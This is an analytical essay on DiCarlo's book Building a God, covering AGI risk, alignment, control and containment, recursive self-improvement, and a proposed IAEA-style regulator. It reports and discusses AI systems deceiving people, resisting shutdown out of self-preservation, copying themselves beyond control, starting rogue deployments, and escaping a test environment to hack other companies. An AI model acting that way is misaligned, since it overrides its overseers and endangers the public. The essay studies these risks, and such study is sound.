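# Christopher DiCarlo's Building a God and its case for governing artificial general intelligence by ethical principles

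## The author, the book and the idea of building a god

*Building a God*, subtitled *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It*, is a book for general readers by the Canadian philosopher Christopher DiCarlo. Prometheus Books, an imprint of Globe Pequot, published the 352-page book on 21 January 2025. DiCarlo argues that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people is probably coming and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. He argues that governments should regulate its development together, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The book's central question, highlighted in a review in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, is how to build a superintelligent machine "that only helps us and can never harm us".

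### DiCarlo's career

DiCarlo, born in 1962, has spent most of his career teaching people how to reason. His earlier books include *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, a guide to asking critical questions, and *So You Think You Can Think*. He founded a consultancy, Critical Thinking Solutions, and according to the podcaster Mitch Joel, he has taught critical thinking in prisons and corporate boardrooms and lectured at Harvard as a postdoc. According to the episode notes of Andrew Keen's podcast Keen On America, he now teaches in the biology department of the University of Toronto and at the Life Institute of Toronto Metropolitan University. He has also lobbied Ontario's politicians to put critical thinking into high schools, which has led to some pilot projects. In a 2024 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for the Good Men Project, an online magazine, he called getting the subject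 into schools the toughest thing of his career.

DiCarlo works on AI as senior researcher and ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a non-profit think tank that maps out ways AI might develop, recommends policies for governing it, and informs the public about its risks. The think tank grew out of a research collaboration that David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain began in 2017. The book is part of its public-information work, and its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes the book as the AI Awareness programme's largest initiative so far. The organisation put $40,000 of its $950,000 budget for 2024 into publicity for the book and planned a tour of talks and town-hall discussions in the United States and Canada from May 2025.

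*Building a God* is therefore a work of advocacy as well as philosophy. Convergence's funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund efforts to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that his job is to "bang this gong as loudly as possible", because most people have no idea what AI companies are trying to build and have a right to vote for politicians who understand it.

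### OSTOK, the machine DiCarlo wanted to build

In the 1990s DiCarlo wanted to build the machine himself. He called the plan the OSTOK Project. *Will Artificial Intelligence bolster or destroy humanity?* (Payne, 2022), the notes to a Centre for Inquiry Canada podcast, gives the full name as the Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge. DiCarlo described the project to Jacobsen as an "inference machine", a computer that would draw conclusions from information better than any person can. He compared it to other instruments. People build telescopes to see distant things and microscopes to see small ones, so why not build a big brain to think better? He hoped it would find cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease and work out what to do about climate change.

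DiCarlo never got the financial or political backing for OSTOK. He also lacked the computing power and quantities of digital text that the neural networks behind ChatGPT depend on, which nobody had in the 1990s. His account of OSTOK describes a purpose more than a design. For safety, he meant to keep the machine in a "box", so that outsiders could not hack into it and it could not get out. He also drafted an international accord to govern such machines, because he expected somebody to build one eventually.

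DiCarlo says that he had planned to give the rest of his working life to critical thinking until OpenAI, the company run by Sam Altman, released ChatGPT. He and others in the field then concluded that very powerful AI was "more like four years away" and not at least forty. This account simplifies the history a little, because he was already working on the subject. He had published an article on conscious machines in 2016, and Payne's podcast notes from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, describe him discussing OSTOK and how to avoid a "robotic apocalypse". ChatGPT seems to have made the subject more urgent for him. In that 2022 conversation, DiCarlo and the host, Leslie Rosenblood, soon found that the hardest question was what people would want a perfectly functioning AI to do, which had little to do with engineering.

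### How the book proceeds

The table of contents of *Building a God* lists two main parts, "AI and What We Should Know about It" and "AI and What We Can Do about It", followed by appendixes and a glossary. In the plan DiCarlo described to Jacobsen, each part has three chapters. The first three cover the history of AI, its benefits and its harms, in that order. The second part opens with chapter 4, "Critical Thinking and Ethical Reasoning", which teaches readers to build an argument and to base a moral judgement on an ethical theory.

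DiCarlo puts a course in reasoning at the centre of his book on AI policy because the experts disagree so widely. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, sees nothing to worry about, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, expects it to kill everyone. DiCarlo thinks nobody can yet settle which of them is closer to the truth. If he is right, readers cannot simply defer to an authority, and they need a method for judging claims under uncertainty before they can judge a policy.

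### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

DiCarlo sorts AI systems by the range and level of their abilities. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) does only the tasks its makers built it for. His example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that will never choose a different job. Narrow systems can still outperform the best people at a particular task. DiCarlo recalls the computers that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and a top professional at Go, each after sceptics had doubted that a machine could do it. The chess computer was narrow because it could not have answered quiz questions, for example.

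Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. DiCarlo often uses a stricter definition, and told Jacobsen that AGI would be superior to humans "in every way". Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is a system far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, and is the god of the book's title. On a podcast of the comedy company The Second City in May 2025, DiCarlo called it the final type of AI, when AI "becomes godlike".

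DiCarlo's loose use of "AGI" blurs the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI already surpasses people in every way, the two hardly differ, and a forecast that AGI is four years off is also a forecast that a god is four years off. The more usual definition leaves a gap between them, and anyone who expects AI to cross it quickly has to explain how. DiCarlo's explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

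Language models don't fit the scheme well either. When DiCarlo told Jacobsen in 2024 that existing AI was narrow, ChatGPT could already write essays, explain tax rules and produce working code. The general-purpose models of late 2026 fit that description even less, and a Roomba is a poor comparison for them. It makes more sense to treat generality as a matter of degree, in which case the public may never see a clear moment when AGI arrives.

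DiCarlo leaves open how artificial general intelligence would be achieved, and he describes three schools of thought. One holds that more computing power, data and energy will be enough. Another holds that a machine needs a body, or at least some experience of moving through space and time, before it can think as people do. A third expects general intelligence to come from a large number of systems that work separately and share what they learn. He also considers the more modest aim of building very capable systems that each do one thing, such as planning a trip to California, and can never pursue any other goal. He calls these "AGI angels", as opposed to an "AGI god" that does everything. The angels look safer, but DiCarlo reports the objection that somebody will eventually combine them, because customers will prefer one system that does everything.

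### Alignment, control and containment

DiCarlo asks three questions, in order, about whichever kind of system arrives. Can people align it with human values? If not, can they control it? If not, can they at least contain it?

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the three. Suppose an electricity company has an AI system run a regional power grid and instructs it to prevent unplanned blackouts. Alignment concerns the system's goals and conduct. An aligned system keeps the lights on, as the company and its customers intended. A misaligned one might follow the instruction literally by cutting off whole towns on a schedule, so that every blackout is planned.

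The engineers have control if they can overrule the system's commands, keep it on a closed network or switch it off, whatever its goals are. A badly misaligned system may still be under control, in which case the towns get their power back as soon as an engineer steps in.

Containment becomes the issue after control has failed. Suppose the system has copied itself onto computers outside the company, so no single switch can stop it. The engineers can still contain it if they can cut those computers off, disconnect the neighbouring grids and run the substations by hand. The region would be badly disrupted for a week, but the disruption would not spread to the rest of the country. Many other writers on AI safety use "containment" for the closed network, or "box", that holds a system. DiCarlo treats boxing as a form of control and reserves "containment" for a system that has already escaped.

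The three lines of defence that the questions suggest are less independent than their order implies. A system clever enough to evade the engineers who control it will probably also be good at evading the people trying to contain it, so containment is weakest in the cases that call for it. DiCarlo seems to accept this. He told Jacobsen that by the time anyone thinks of turning such a system off, it will already have worked out how to outmanoeuvre them. He says there is no second chance with AI, and compares the heads of the AI companies to showmen who assure their audience that King Kong's chains will hold.

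### What the god metaphor claims

The title is first of all about where morals come from. In the old story, as DiCarlo tells it, the gods existed first and gave people rules to live by. Now people exist first, and they have to decide what rules to give a machine they are building that may become far more powerful than they are. A lawgiving god had both power and moral authority over people. People would also be weaker than a superintelligence, but they would have to supply its morals.

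The metaphor implies that the machine would have an intellect above any human one. DiCarlo defines genius as seeing connections that others have missed, and he expects a superintelligence to do this on a scale nobody can follow. The metaphor also implies powers that look miraculous, and he cites the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Finally, it implies that people would rank second on the planet, and DiCarlo asked Jacobsen whether humans are "ready to be number 2".

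Other attributes of a god do not carry over to the machine. People make it, so it is not the creator of the world, and its magic is only apparent. It need not be all-knowing either, although Keen On America presents the book as a chapter in the "long history of creating an all-knowing God". The machine can only reason from the information it has, and even perfect reasoning cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. DiCarlo says that nobody knows whether it will be conscious. Most importantly, calling the machine a god does not mean that it will be good. Believers have usually trusted their god to be just, but DiCarlo worries that this one could be vengeful or come to regard people as a quaint part of the past.

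The metaphor is weakest where it moves from intellect to power. OSTOK, as DiCarlo planned it, would have out-thought everyone but only answered questions from inside its box, which makes it more like an oracle than a god. To become dangerous in the way he fears, it would also need goals to pursue and some access to the world, such as a connection to a power grid or people willing to act on its advice. Convergence's early announcement of the book did include goals, describing its subject as an "agentic, super-intelligent being", where "agentic" means able to act on its own towards a goal. Companies have commercial reasons to add both goals and access, because a system that can carry out a task is worth more to a customer than one that can only describe it.

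Giving a superintelligence moral rules would also be difficult. Handing down rules worked in the old story because the rule-giver could enforce them, but people would not have that power over a superintelligence. One danger DiCarlo raised with Keen is that such a system might one day develop its own ethical framework.

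## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

DiCarlo's case for regulation rests on an argument about risk. He made it to Jacobsen conversationally, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. If developers keep adding computing power and data to their AI systems, they will eventually build AGI.
2. An AGI that can improve itself will soon become a superintelligence.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligence is aligned, or how to control or contain it if it isn't.
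4. If people lose control of a superintelligence, they will not get it back.
5. So people should take precautions now, even if the chance of catastrophe is only 5%.

The conclusion requires much less than certainty. Someone might see an even chance of each of four steps: that AGI arrives, that it then becomes superintelligent, that people then fail to control it, and that the failure is permanent. Multiplying these chances gives a risk of about 6%. To get well below 5%, a critic has to show that at least one step is unlikely, not just raise slight doubts about all of them.

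### Whether AGI will come

DiCarlo tells Jacobsen that companies will reach AGI if they keep scaling up. But he also quotes the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, who calls AGI inevitable and thinks the date hardly matters, because it will arrive even if it takes fifty years. The notes to Keen On America describe the book in similarly confident terms, as a warning about systems that "will eventually exceed all human intelligence".

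The conditional claim is easier to defend than a claim of inevitability, because it remains true even if governments stop the work or the companies run out of money or electricity. Inevitability also fits poorly with DiCarlo's purpose, because he wants voters to change what happens. In *Machine Evolution*, an essay in Humanist Perspectives, he and two colleagues take the more hopeful view that the evolution of AI "is not predetermined".

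Even the conditional claim, that AGI will arrive if developers keep adding computing power, assumes that the scaling camp is right among the three DiCarlo describes. If the embodiment camp is right, developers could add computing power to disembodied systems for decades and never reach AGI. If general intelligence comes instead from many systems that pool what they learn, which DiCarlo compares to the Borg of *Star Trek*, AGI might arrive without any single machine qualifying as AGI. It would also be harder to control, since engineers can isolate one machine more easily than a thousand that exchange information.

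DiCarlo admits that AI has had "summers", when everything looks promising, followed by "winters" of about a decade. In 2024 he wrote that most forecasts put AGI two to ten years away, and no winter has come since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures, which seems to date from the release of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, so at least some of the speed-up probably came from a new method and not only from more computing power and data.

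### Techno-selection and the step to superintelligence

DiCarlo relies on recursive self-improvement to explain how AGI could become superintelligence. His own term for this stage in the history of life is techno-selection. Under natural selection, the environment determines which organisms survive and reproduce. Under artificial selection, people choose, as when breeders turned the grey wolf into the dachshund, or when phone buyers preferred touchscreens and manufacturers dropped the keypad. Under techno-selection, machines choose and direct the design of their own successors.

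DiCarlo calls this process Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist who wrote before Darwin. Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so a giraffe that stretched for high leaves would have longer-necked calves. Long necks actually spread over many generations, because giraffes born with longer necks fed better and left more young. With machines, a designer can copy an improvement straight into the next model. *Machine Evolution* adds other reasons why machines can change faster than species. Designers can compare many solutions before building any, skip random variations that would mostly fail, and revive an old idea that no current machine uses.

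The comparison is less useful for showing that progress will speed up once machines take over, because human manufacturers already build on what they have, and *Machine Evolution* describes them as Lamarckian too. A reader of an earlier version, which Bullock, DiCarlo and Mckernon posted online, objected that evolution is slow and blind, while machine learning researchers work deliberately. The reply conceded that the comparison was "pretty inexact" and said the authors had introduced artificial selection as a separate idea for this reason.

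Whether AI self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose people take twelve months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every improvement needs the same amount of work, the next generation takes six months, the one after it three, and so on. Any number of generations would take less than two years in total, until a physical limit such as the supply of chips slowed progress. Yudkowsky calls this sudden take-off "foom", a word DiCarlo borrows. But if each improvement needs twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and every generation takes twelve months. If each needs three times as much, progress slows, with generations taking 12 months, then 18, then 27.

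DiCarlo had little evidence about which of these cases is closest to reality. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, has since provided more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If these estimates are right, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

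The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

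Even a true doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress would fall well short of runaway self-improvement. At a steady double pace, the company would make two years of its old progress every year, and people would still have time to notice and respond. Runaway self-improvement requires the acceleration itself to keep growing, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is very worried by the same findings, but allows that the estimates could be wrong, that research could still hit a bottleneck, or that the results could matter less than people expect.

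DiCarlo's second premise therefore looks much stronger than it did when the book came out, though METR mostly measured AI helping people do research. Full techno-selection, in which machines decide what their successors should be like, would go further. *Machine Evolution* also offers a looser definition, which requires only that machines direct their own evolution "at least in part". By that definition, techno-selection may already have begun.

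### A machine that obeys a badly stated goal

DiCarlo repeatedly says that "nobody knows" what a superintelligence would do. This uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect harm. He gives two accounts of how harm might come about, which depend on different assumptions about the machine.

In one of DiCarlo's scenarios, the machine does exactly what people tell it to. His example comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Rick leaves his granddaughter Summer in his spaceship and orders the ship to "keep Summer safe". A man bangs on the ship and frightens her, so the ship kills him. Summer tells it not to do that again. When another man approaches, the ship fires a laser into his spine and paralyses him. Her correction rules out only one terrible way of carrying out the order, so the ship uses another. She would have to think of every unacceptable method in advance, as would people writing instructions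 for a very capable machine.

DiCarlo also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI system that makes paperclips. The system works well and delights its owners until it runs out of raw material. It then works out that human bodies contain matter it could use, so it deceives people and eventually kills them to make more paperclips. This fault is more worrying than the spaceship's, which shows up the first time somebody knocks, because testing could miss it. The paperclip maker behaves perfectly while it has enough wire, so its owners have no reason to look for a fault until it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

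Understanding what people want is different from having it as a goal. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do. This distinction weakens the obvious objection that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also understand that nobody wanted it to do such harm to make paperclips. Current language models are already fairly good at working out what a person means by a clumsy request. But it is still an open question whether training gives a system the goals its developers intended or only goals that produce the same behaviour in training, and even better understanding would not show which goals the system has.

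### A machine that protects itself

In DiCarlo's other account, a machine becomes conscious and refuses to be switched off. He developed this account in his 2016 article on conscious machines, where he argued that an AI system without consciousness must follow its program. Self-awareness and self-preservation worried him most.

The article defines consciousness by its functions. A conscious being perceives its environment, as all animals do, but it is also aware of its own awareness and understands itself as both distinct from its surroundings and part of them. It can see how its beliefs relate to the world and revise them by trial and error, which improves its chances of surviving and reproducing. DiCarlo calls the danger of building a conscious machine the Frankenstein Effect, in which inventors become so absorbed in what they can make that they neglect the possible consequences. In the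 worst case, the machine reacts unpredictably, and perhaps violently, when people try to limit it or shut it down.

DiCarlo doubts that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would help. Asimov's robots may not injure people or allow them to come to harm, must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and may protect themselves only when neither of the other laws forbids it. DiCarlo objects that a self-aware machine might reverse the order and value its own existence most. The laws also have another weakness, since a robot that must never allow anyone to come to harm could obey by locking everybody indoors.

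DiCarlo also considers a kill switch modeled on the one in *Jurassic Park*, where scientists make the dinosaurs dependent on a dietary supplement so that none can live outside the park. The precedent isn't encouraging, because according to a note in his article, the dinosaurs in the sequels survive by eating foods that contain the same nutrient.

*Publishers Weekly* complained that DiCarlo warns of an AI that gains consciousness "by means unspecified". The complaint is fair and also applies to the earlier article, which calls consciousness an emergent property without explaining what it would emerge from. *Machine Evolution* is more cautious, raising the questions of how anyone would know that a machine was conscious and why its consciousness should resemble a human's, given that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

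Being conscious is also different from wanting to survive. People have both, but natural selection gave them the wish to live, because ancestors who lacked it left fewer descendants. A machine might be fully aware of itself and not mind being switched off. DiCarlo's definition obscures this difference by describing consciousness partly in terms of what it does for survival. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems evolve too, and so will acquire the same instincts. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*, and Boudry's plain-language essay of the same title warns against projecting "our own Darwinian demons" onto AI. He may be right, because developers choose which AI systems to keep, much as people bred dogs from wolves largely for qualities they liked. This would be less reassuring under techno-selection, when people would no longer be doing the choosing.

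A machine can have a reason to protect itself without any instinct or inner life. A machine built to make paperclips cannot make them when it is off, so if it can plan ahead, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The same is true of almost any other goal. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would adopt the same useful means, such as staying on and gathering resources. This is the best reply to *Publishers Weekly*. The argument does not require consciousness, and DiCarlo weakens it when he makes consciousness sound essential. *Machine Evolution* is more convincing when it says that techno-selection can occur whether or not the machines are aware of anything.

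Some evidence on this now comes from real systems. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This finding concerns what the agents could have done, and a small rogue deployment is far less serious than a superintelligence taking over a power grid. Still, these companies employ many of the world's experts on alignment and control, and METR could not rule out a small failure of both.

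### Whether a failure could be undone

People can recover from most technological failures, for example by recalling faulty cars or grounding aircraft until engineers find the cause. DiCarlo thinks they could not correct a superintelligence in this way, because it would outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to switch it off.

The claim that there is no second chance is convincing for a system that is already far beyond human intelligence and spread across the world's computers, but less convincing for the systems that will come before it. If AI improves gradually, a weaker system will probably try something harmful and get caught, and developers can learn from the attempt. If it improves in a foom, there may be no early failure to learn from. The claim therefore depends heavily on the speed of self-improvement. METR's doubled pace leaves time for early failures, but less each year if the acceleration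 continues. Even if improvement is gradual, developers can't learn from early failures if a system, like the paperclip maker, conceals its faults until it is strong.

### What a 5% risk justifies

DiCarlo places himself between Andreessen, who holds that people have controlled earlier technologies and will control AI too, and Yudkowsky, who wants its development shut down now. He calls himself a realist, not a doomsayer. He told Jacobsen in 2024 that estimates of the likelihood of harm to humankind ranged from 5 to 20%, and argued that even if the risk is only 5%, people should bring it as close to zero as possible.

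He didn't say whose estimates these were, or how much harm they referred to. Estimates from 2026 are no easier to combine into one number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. That same month, Mowshowitz wrote that full recursive self-improvement within about a year would be "likely to cause everyone to die". These judgements are compatible, since METR was assessing existing models and Mowshowitz was imagining much stronger ones.

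If the figure is 5%, whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and how much harm it does. That harm could be large, because people will die waiting if regulation delays the medical cures that DiCarlo hopes for. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-designed medicine would save five million lives a year and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth. A precaution that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives on average, which would justify delaying the medicine by up to 16 years. A cut to only 4.9% would save eight million on average and justify a delay of about 19 months. Counting the future generations who would never be born would justify a much longer delay in both cases.

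The severity of the catastrophe matters just as much. If the 5% is the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, eliminating the risk saves 50,000 lives on average, and a four-day delay would lead to more deaths than that. DiCarlo moves between human extinction and what he calls "nasty stuff", but his argument for accepting large sacrifices works only for something close to extinction.

Many precautions would have far smaller downsides than a long delay. Requiring companies to register their most powerful systems, for example, need not hold up a cancer drug. DiCarlo's "AGI angels", each limited to a single purpose, might provide many of the same medical advances with less danger. A 5% risk of extinction easily justifies measures like these if they actually reduce that risk.

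By the same arithmetic, a higher estimate of the risk does not automatically make a given precaution more worthwhile. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster could reject mild regulation for almost the opposite of Andreessen's reason, because it would barely reduce the risk. A precaution that binds only one company may achieve very little at any level of risk. If that company waits ten years while its rivals carry on, one of them will build the dangerous system at about the same time.

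## The race between companies and the proposal for an international regulator

DiCarlo thinks people who fear artificial general intelligence keep trying to build it because every leading AI company is in a race. He told Jacobsen that companies and defence agencies are racing because each believes it can align, control or contain the machine, and none wants a rival to build it first. The rivals they fear include one another, China, Iran and North Korea.

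The expected advantage of being first adds to the pressure. In *AI Is About to Outthink Humans*, an article for the Canadian magazine Maclean's, DiCarlo writes that whoever builds AGI first wins, because that machine will tell its owners how to build all the others. In a talk to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara, he cited Sam Harris's claim that the winner would immediately be 50 years ahead. Both claims assume very fast recursive self-improvement. If progress is gradual, a company that comes second loses much less, and companies have more room to be careful.

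### Why competition defeats caution

Even a company that cared only about safety might decide to race. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 2% if it builds AGI carefully, 10% if it hurries, and 20% if its rival builds it first. By its own figures, hurrying is safer than letting the rival win. If the rival makes the same estimates with the roles reversed, both will hurry. An outsider who trusted the two companies equally would want them to slow down together.

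Competition also leaves the decision to build AGI to whichever company is most confident that it is safe. If ten companies could build AGI and nine judge it too dangerous, the tenth builds it, and the result affects everyone. That company may be confident because it has done better safety work, or because it missed a danger that the other nine noticed.

Employees of AI companies now describe their situation in similar terms. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 of them signed a statement citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

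Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offers the best counter-argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies soon take an interest. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without great sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to work for a long delay, which would make a company lose its lead. Amodei accepts that being ahead makes the strategy more effective but also speeds up the whole field.

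Companies do sometimes put caution ahead of speed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. DiCarlo wants companies to be able to pause before such a failure happens.

### AGI angels and an AGI god

A race to build only DiCarlo's single-purpose AGI angels would be less alarming. The nearest existing example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he praised in Santa Barbara. No one worries that AlphaFold will take over a power grid. Biologists knew roughly 194,000 protein structures before it and now have more than 200 million.

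DiCarlo's own example, a planner for a trip to California, is less reassuring because it needs many general abilities, even though it may have only one purpose. A very good planner has to understand airline rules, judge whether a hotel review is honest, write to the hotel and notice that the traveller has a dentist's appointment on the day of the flight. Removing the restriction on its purpose would produce something much closer to an AGI god than a modified AlphaFold would be.

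DiCarlo expects somebody to build the god anyway, partly because customers would prefer it and partly because the founders of AI companies want to be pioneers. He also blames curiosity, the "drive to see what will happen next", which lies behind many of humanity's best discoveries. A general system also saves money, because a developer can sell it to airlines, hospitals and law firms without building a new one for each. Angels that share what they learn might together amount to a god, so a regulator that examined each system separately could approve them all and miss the combination.

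### The accord and what it leaves open

DiCarlo's remedy is a body above the competitors. He says that in the 1990s he drafted an accord for the United Nations (UN) or an independent organisation to develop. It had four main elements:

- a register of who is building what, and where;
- accountability for the builders;
- transparency about their work;
- a body that can punish a company or country for going "too far too fast", and can pull the plug.

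In 2016 DiCarlo publicly called for an international body to regulate the development of AI, and asked who should sit on its boards and why. The publisher's description of his book also asks whether all UN member states should sign a charter or accord, whether governments should create an agency like the IAEA, and what to do about those who refuse to comply. On Joel's podcast, the proposal took the form of AI "Geneva Conventions" or an IAEA for algorithms. These models are quite different, since the Geneva Conventions set rules for conduct in war, while the IAEA has a permanent staff of inspectors.

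The outline leaves the hardest decisions for later, including which countries can join. A treaty open to every country would have more legitimacy, but a handful of countries could agree sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, expects AI to need several institutions with different members, some for governments only and some that include companies. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* also warns against a broad UN agency without a specific mandate.

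The threshold for registration is also unclear, because a company cannot tell from "too far too fast" whether it has to register. California's law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A numerical threshold like this is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a system rather than how dangerous the system is.

DiCarlo also leaves open what inspectors could examine and who would act if they found a violation. If a company broke the limit and its government refused to intervene, shutting down its system would require persuading or coercing a state, which is much harder than turning off a computer.

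The outline also does not explain why a country would sign. Chesterman, a legal scholar who also uses nuclear governance as a model for AI, points to its "grand bargain", in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI could give members access to medical or scientific systems. Such an offer would make DiCarlo's accord more attractive.

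### What the nuclear regulator does

DiCarlo thinks AI is in one way worse than nuclear weapons, which lie dormant until somebody uses them. According to the notes to Keen On America, he argues that AI could destroy humanity without any human intervention. He still takes the nuclear regulator as his model, and a good system for tracking dangerous materials might work for both. But AI inspectors would have to judge whether a system was safe as well as whether its owners were honest. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, whereas an AI company could use every chip for its declared, peaceful purpose and still lose control of what it built.

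The publisher's description also overstates the IAEA's powers by describing it as a regulator of both nuclear energy and nuclear weaponry. National authorities license reactors, while the IAEA sets safety standards. It mostly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under its model safeguards agreement for these countries, the agency covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use and aims to detect in good time if a significant quantity goes missing. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, keep their arsenals outside this system.

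The IAEA has little power to punish countries. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's board. The board tells the country to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can also withdraw its assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend the country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and the same five nuclear powers each have a veto there. An AI agency built on this plan could be powerless against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China.

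Both sides can cite the IAEA's record. In 1992 its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the board reported the country to the Security Council the next year, but enforcement failed and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors failed to detect a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because they concentrated on the sites that the government had declared. The agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

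Experts disagree about whether nuclear governance is a good model for AI. CIRSD, a Serbian think tank, describes it as widely effective, and lists Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who favour an equivalent for AI and several nuclear specialists among those who oppose one. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the two fields are very different. Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the IAEA model has already failed. If that means inspections are useless, it is too harsh, because they caught North Korea. But DiCarlo wants a body that can punish, and the IAEA is a poor model for that. He told Jacobsen that people got the nuclear danger "under control" and credited mutually assured destruction, the fear that any attack would bring a devastating reply, but fear of retaliation would not stop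 a company from losing control of a machine by accident.

### Whether inspectors could track chips like uranium

An AI inspectorate would need something physical to track. DiCarlo asks whether advanced chips could serve this purpose, as uranium and plutonium do for nuclear inspectors, and answers "maybe yes, maybe no". Nvidia designs the best chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and the United States restricts their export.

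The hard case for a regulator is a training run that nobody declares. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. One Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in practice, would need about 8,000 years. The company could finish in 100 days with 29,000 of these chips, which would draw about 40 megawatts with cooling, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A newcomer would struggle to buy that many chips and that much electricity in secret.

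An established company could hide training much more easily. If it had registered a data centre with 100,000 chips and declared that they were used to answer customers' questions, it could secretly switch 29,000 of them to training without moving any. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they can't examine a chip to find out what it calculated last month. They would need tamper-proof records of the chips' work, or measurements of the traffic between chips, which could reveal training because it keeps thousands of them exchanging data. Companies would resist giving outsiders this access because it might expose their commercial secrets.

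The inspectors' task would get harder with time. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, training the same model would require only about 3,600 chips after three years. A trained model is also a computer file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, which is impossible with uranium. Tracking chips could therefore make it difficult for a new competitor to enter the race unseen, but would do less to restrain the companies already in it, which worry DiCarlo most.

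### The public's right to decide

DiCarlo's case for regulation rests partly on its chances of success and partly on his belief that people have a right to know about a risk that others are imposing on them and to vote on it. He told Jacobsen that if an AI system escaped and shut down electricity grids, people would be very angry and ask why no one had consulted them. A town would expect a say before someone built a chemical plant beside it, and the risk from superintelligence extends to everyone.

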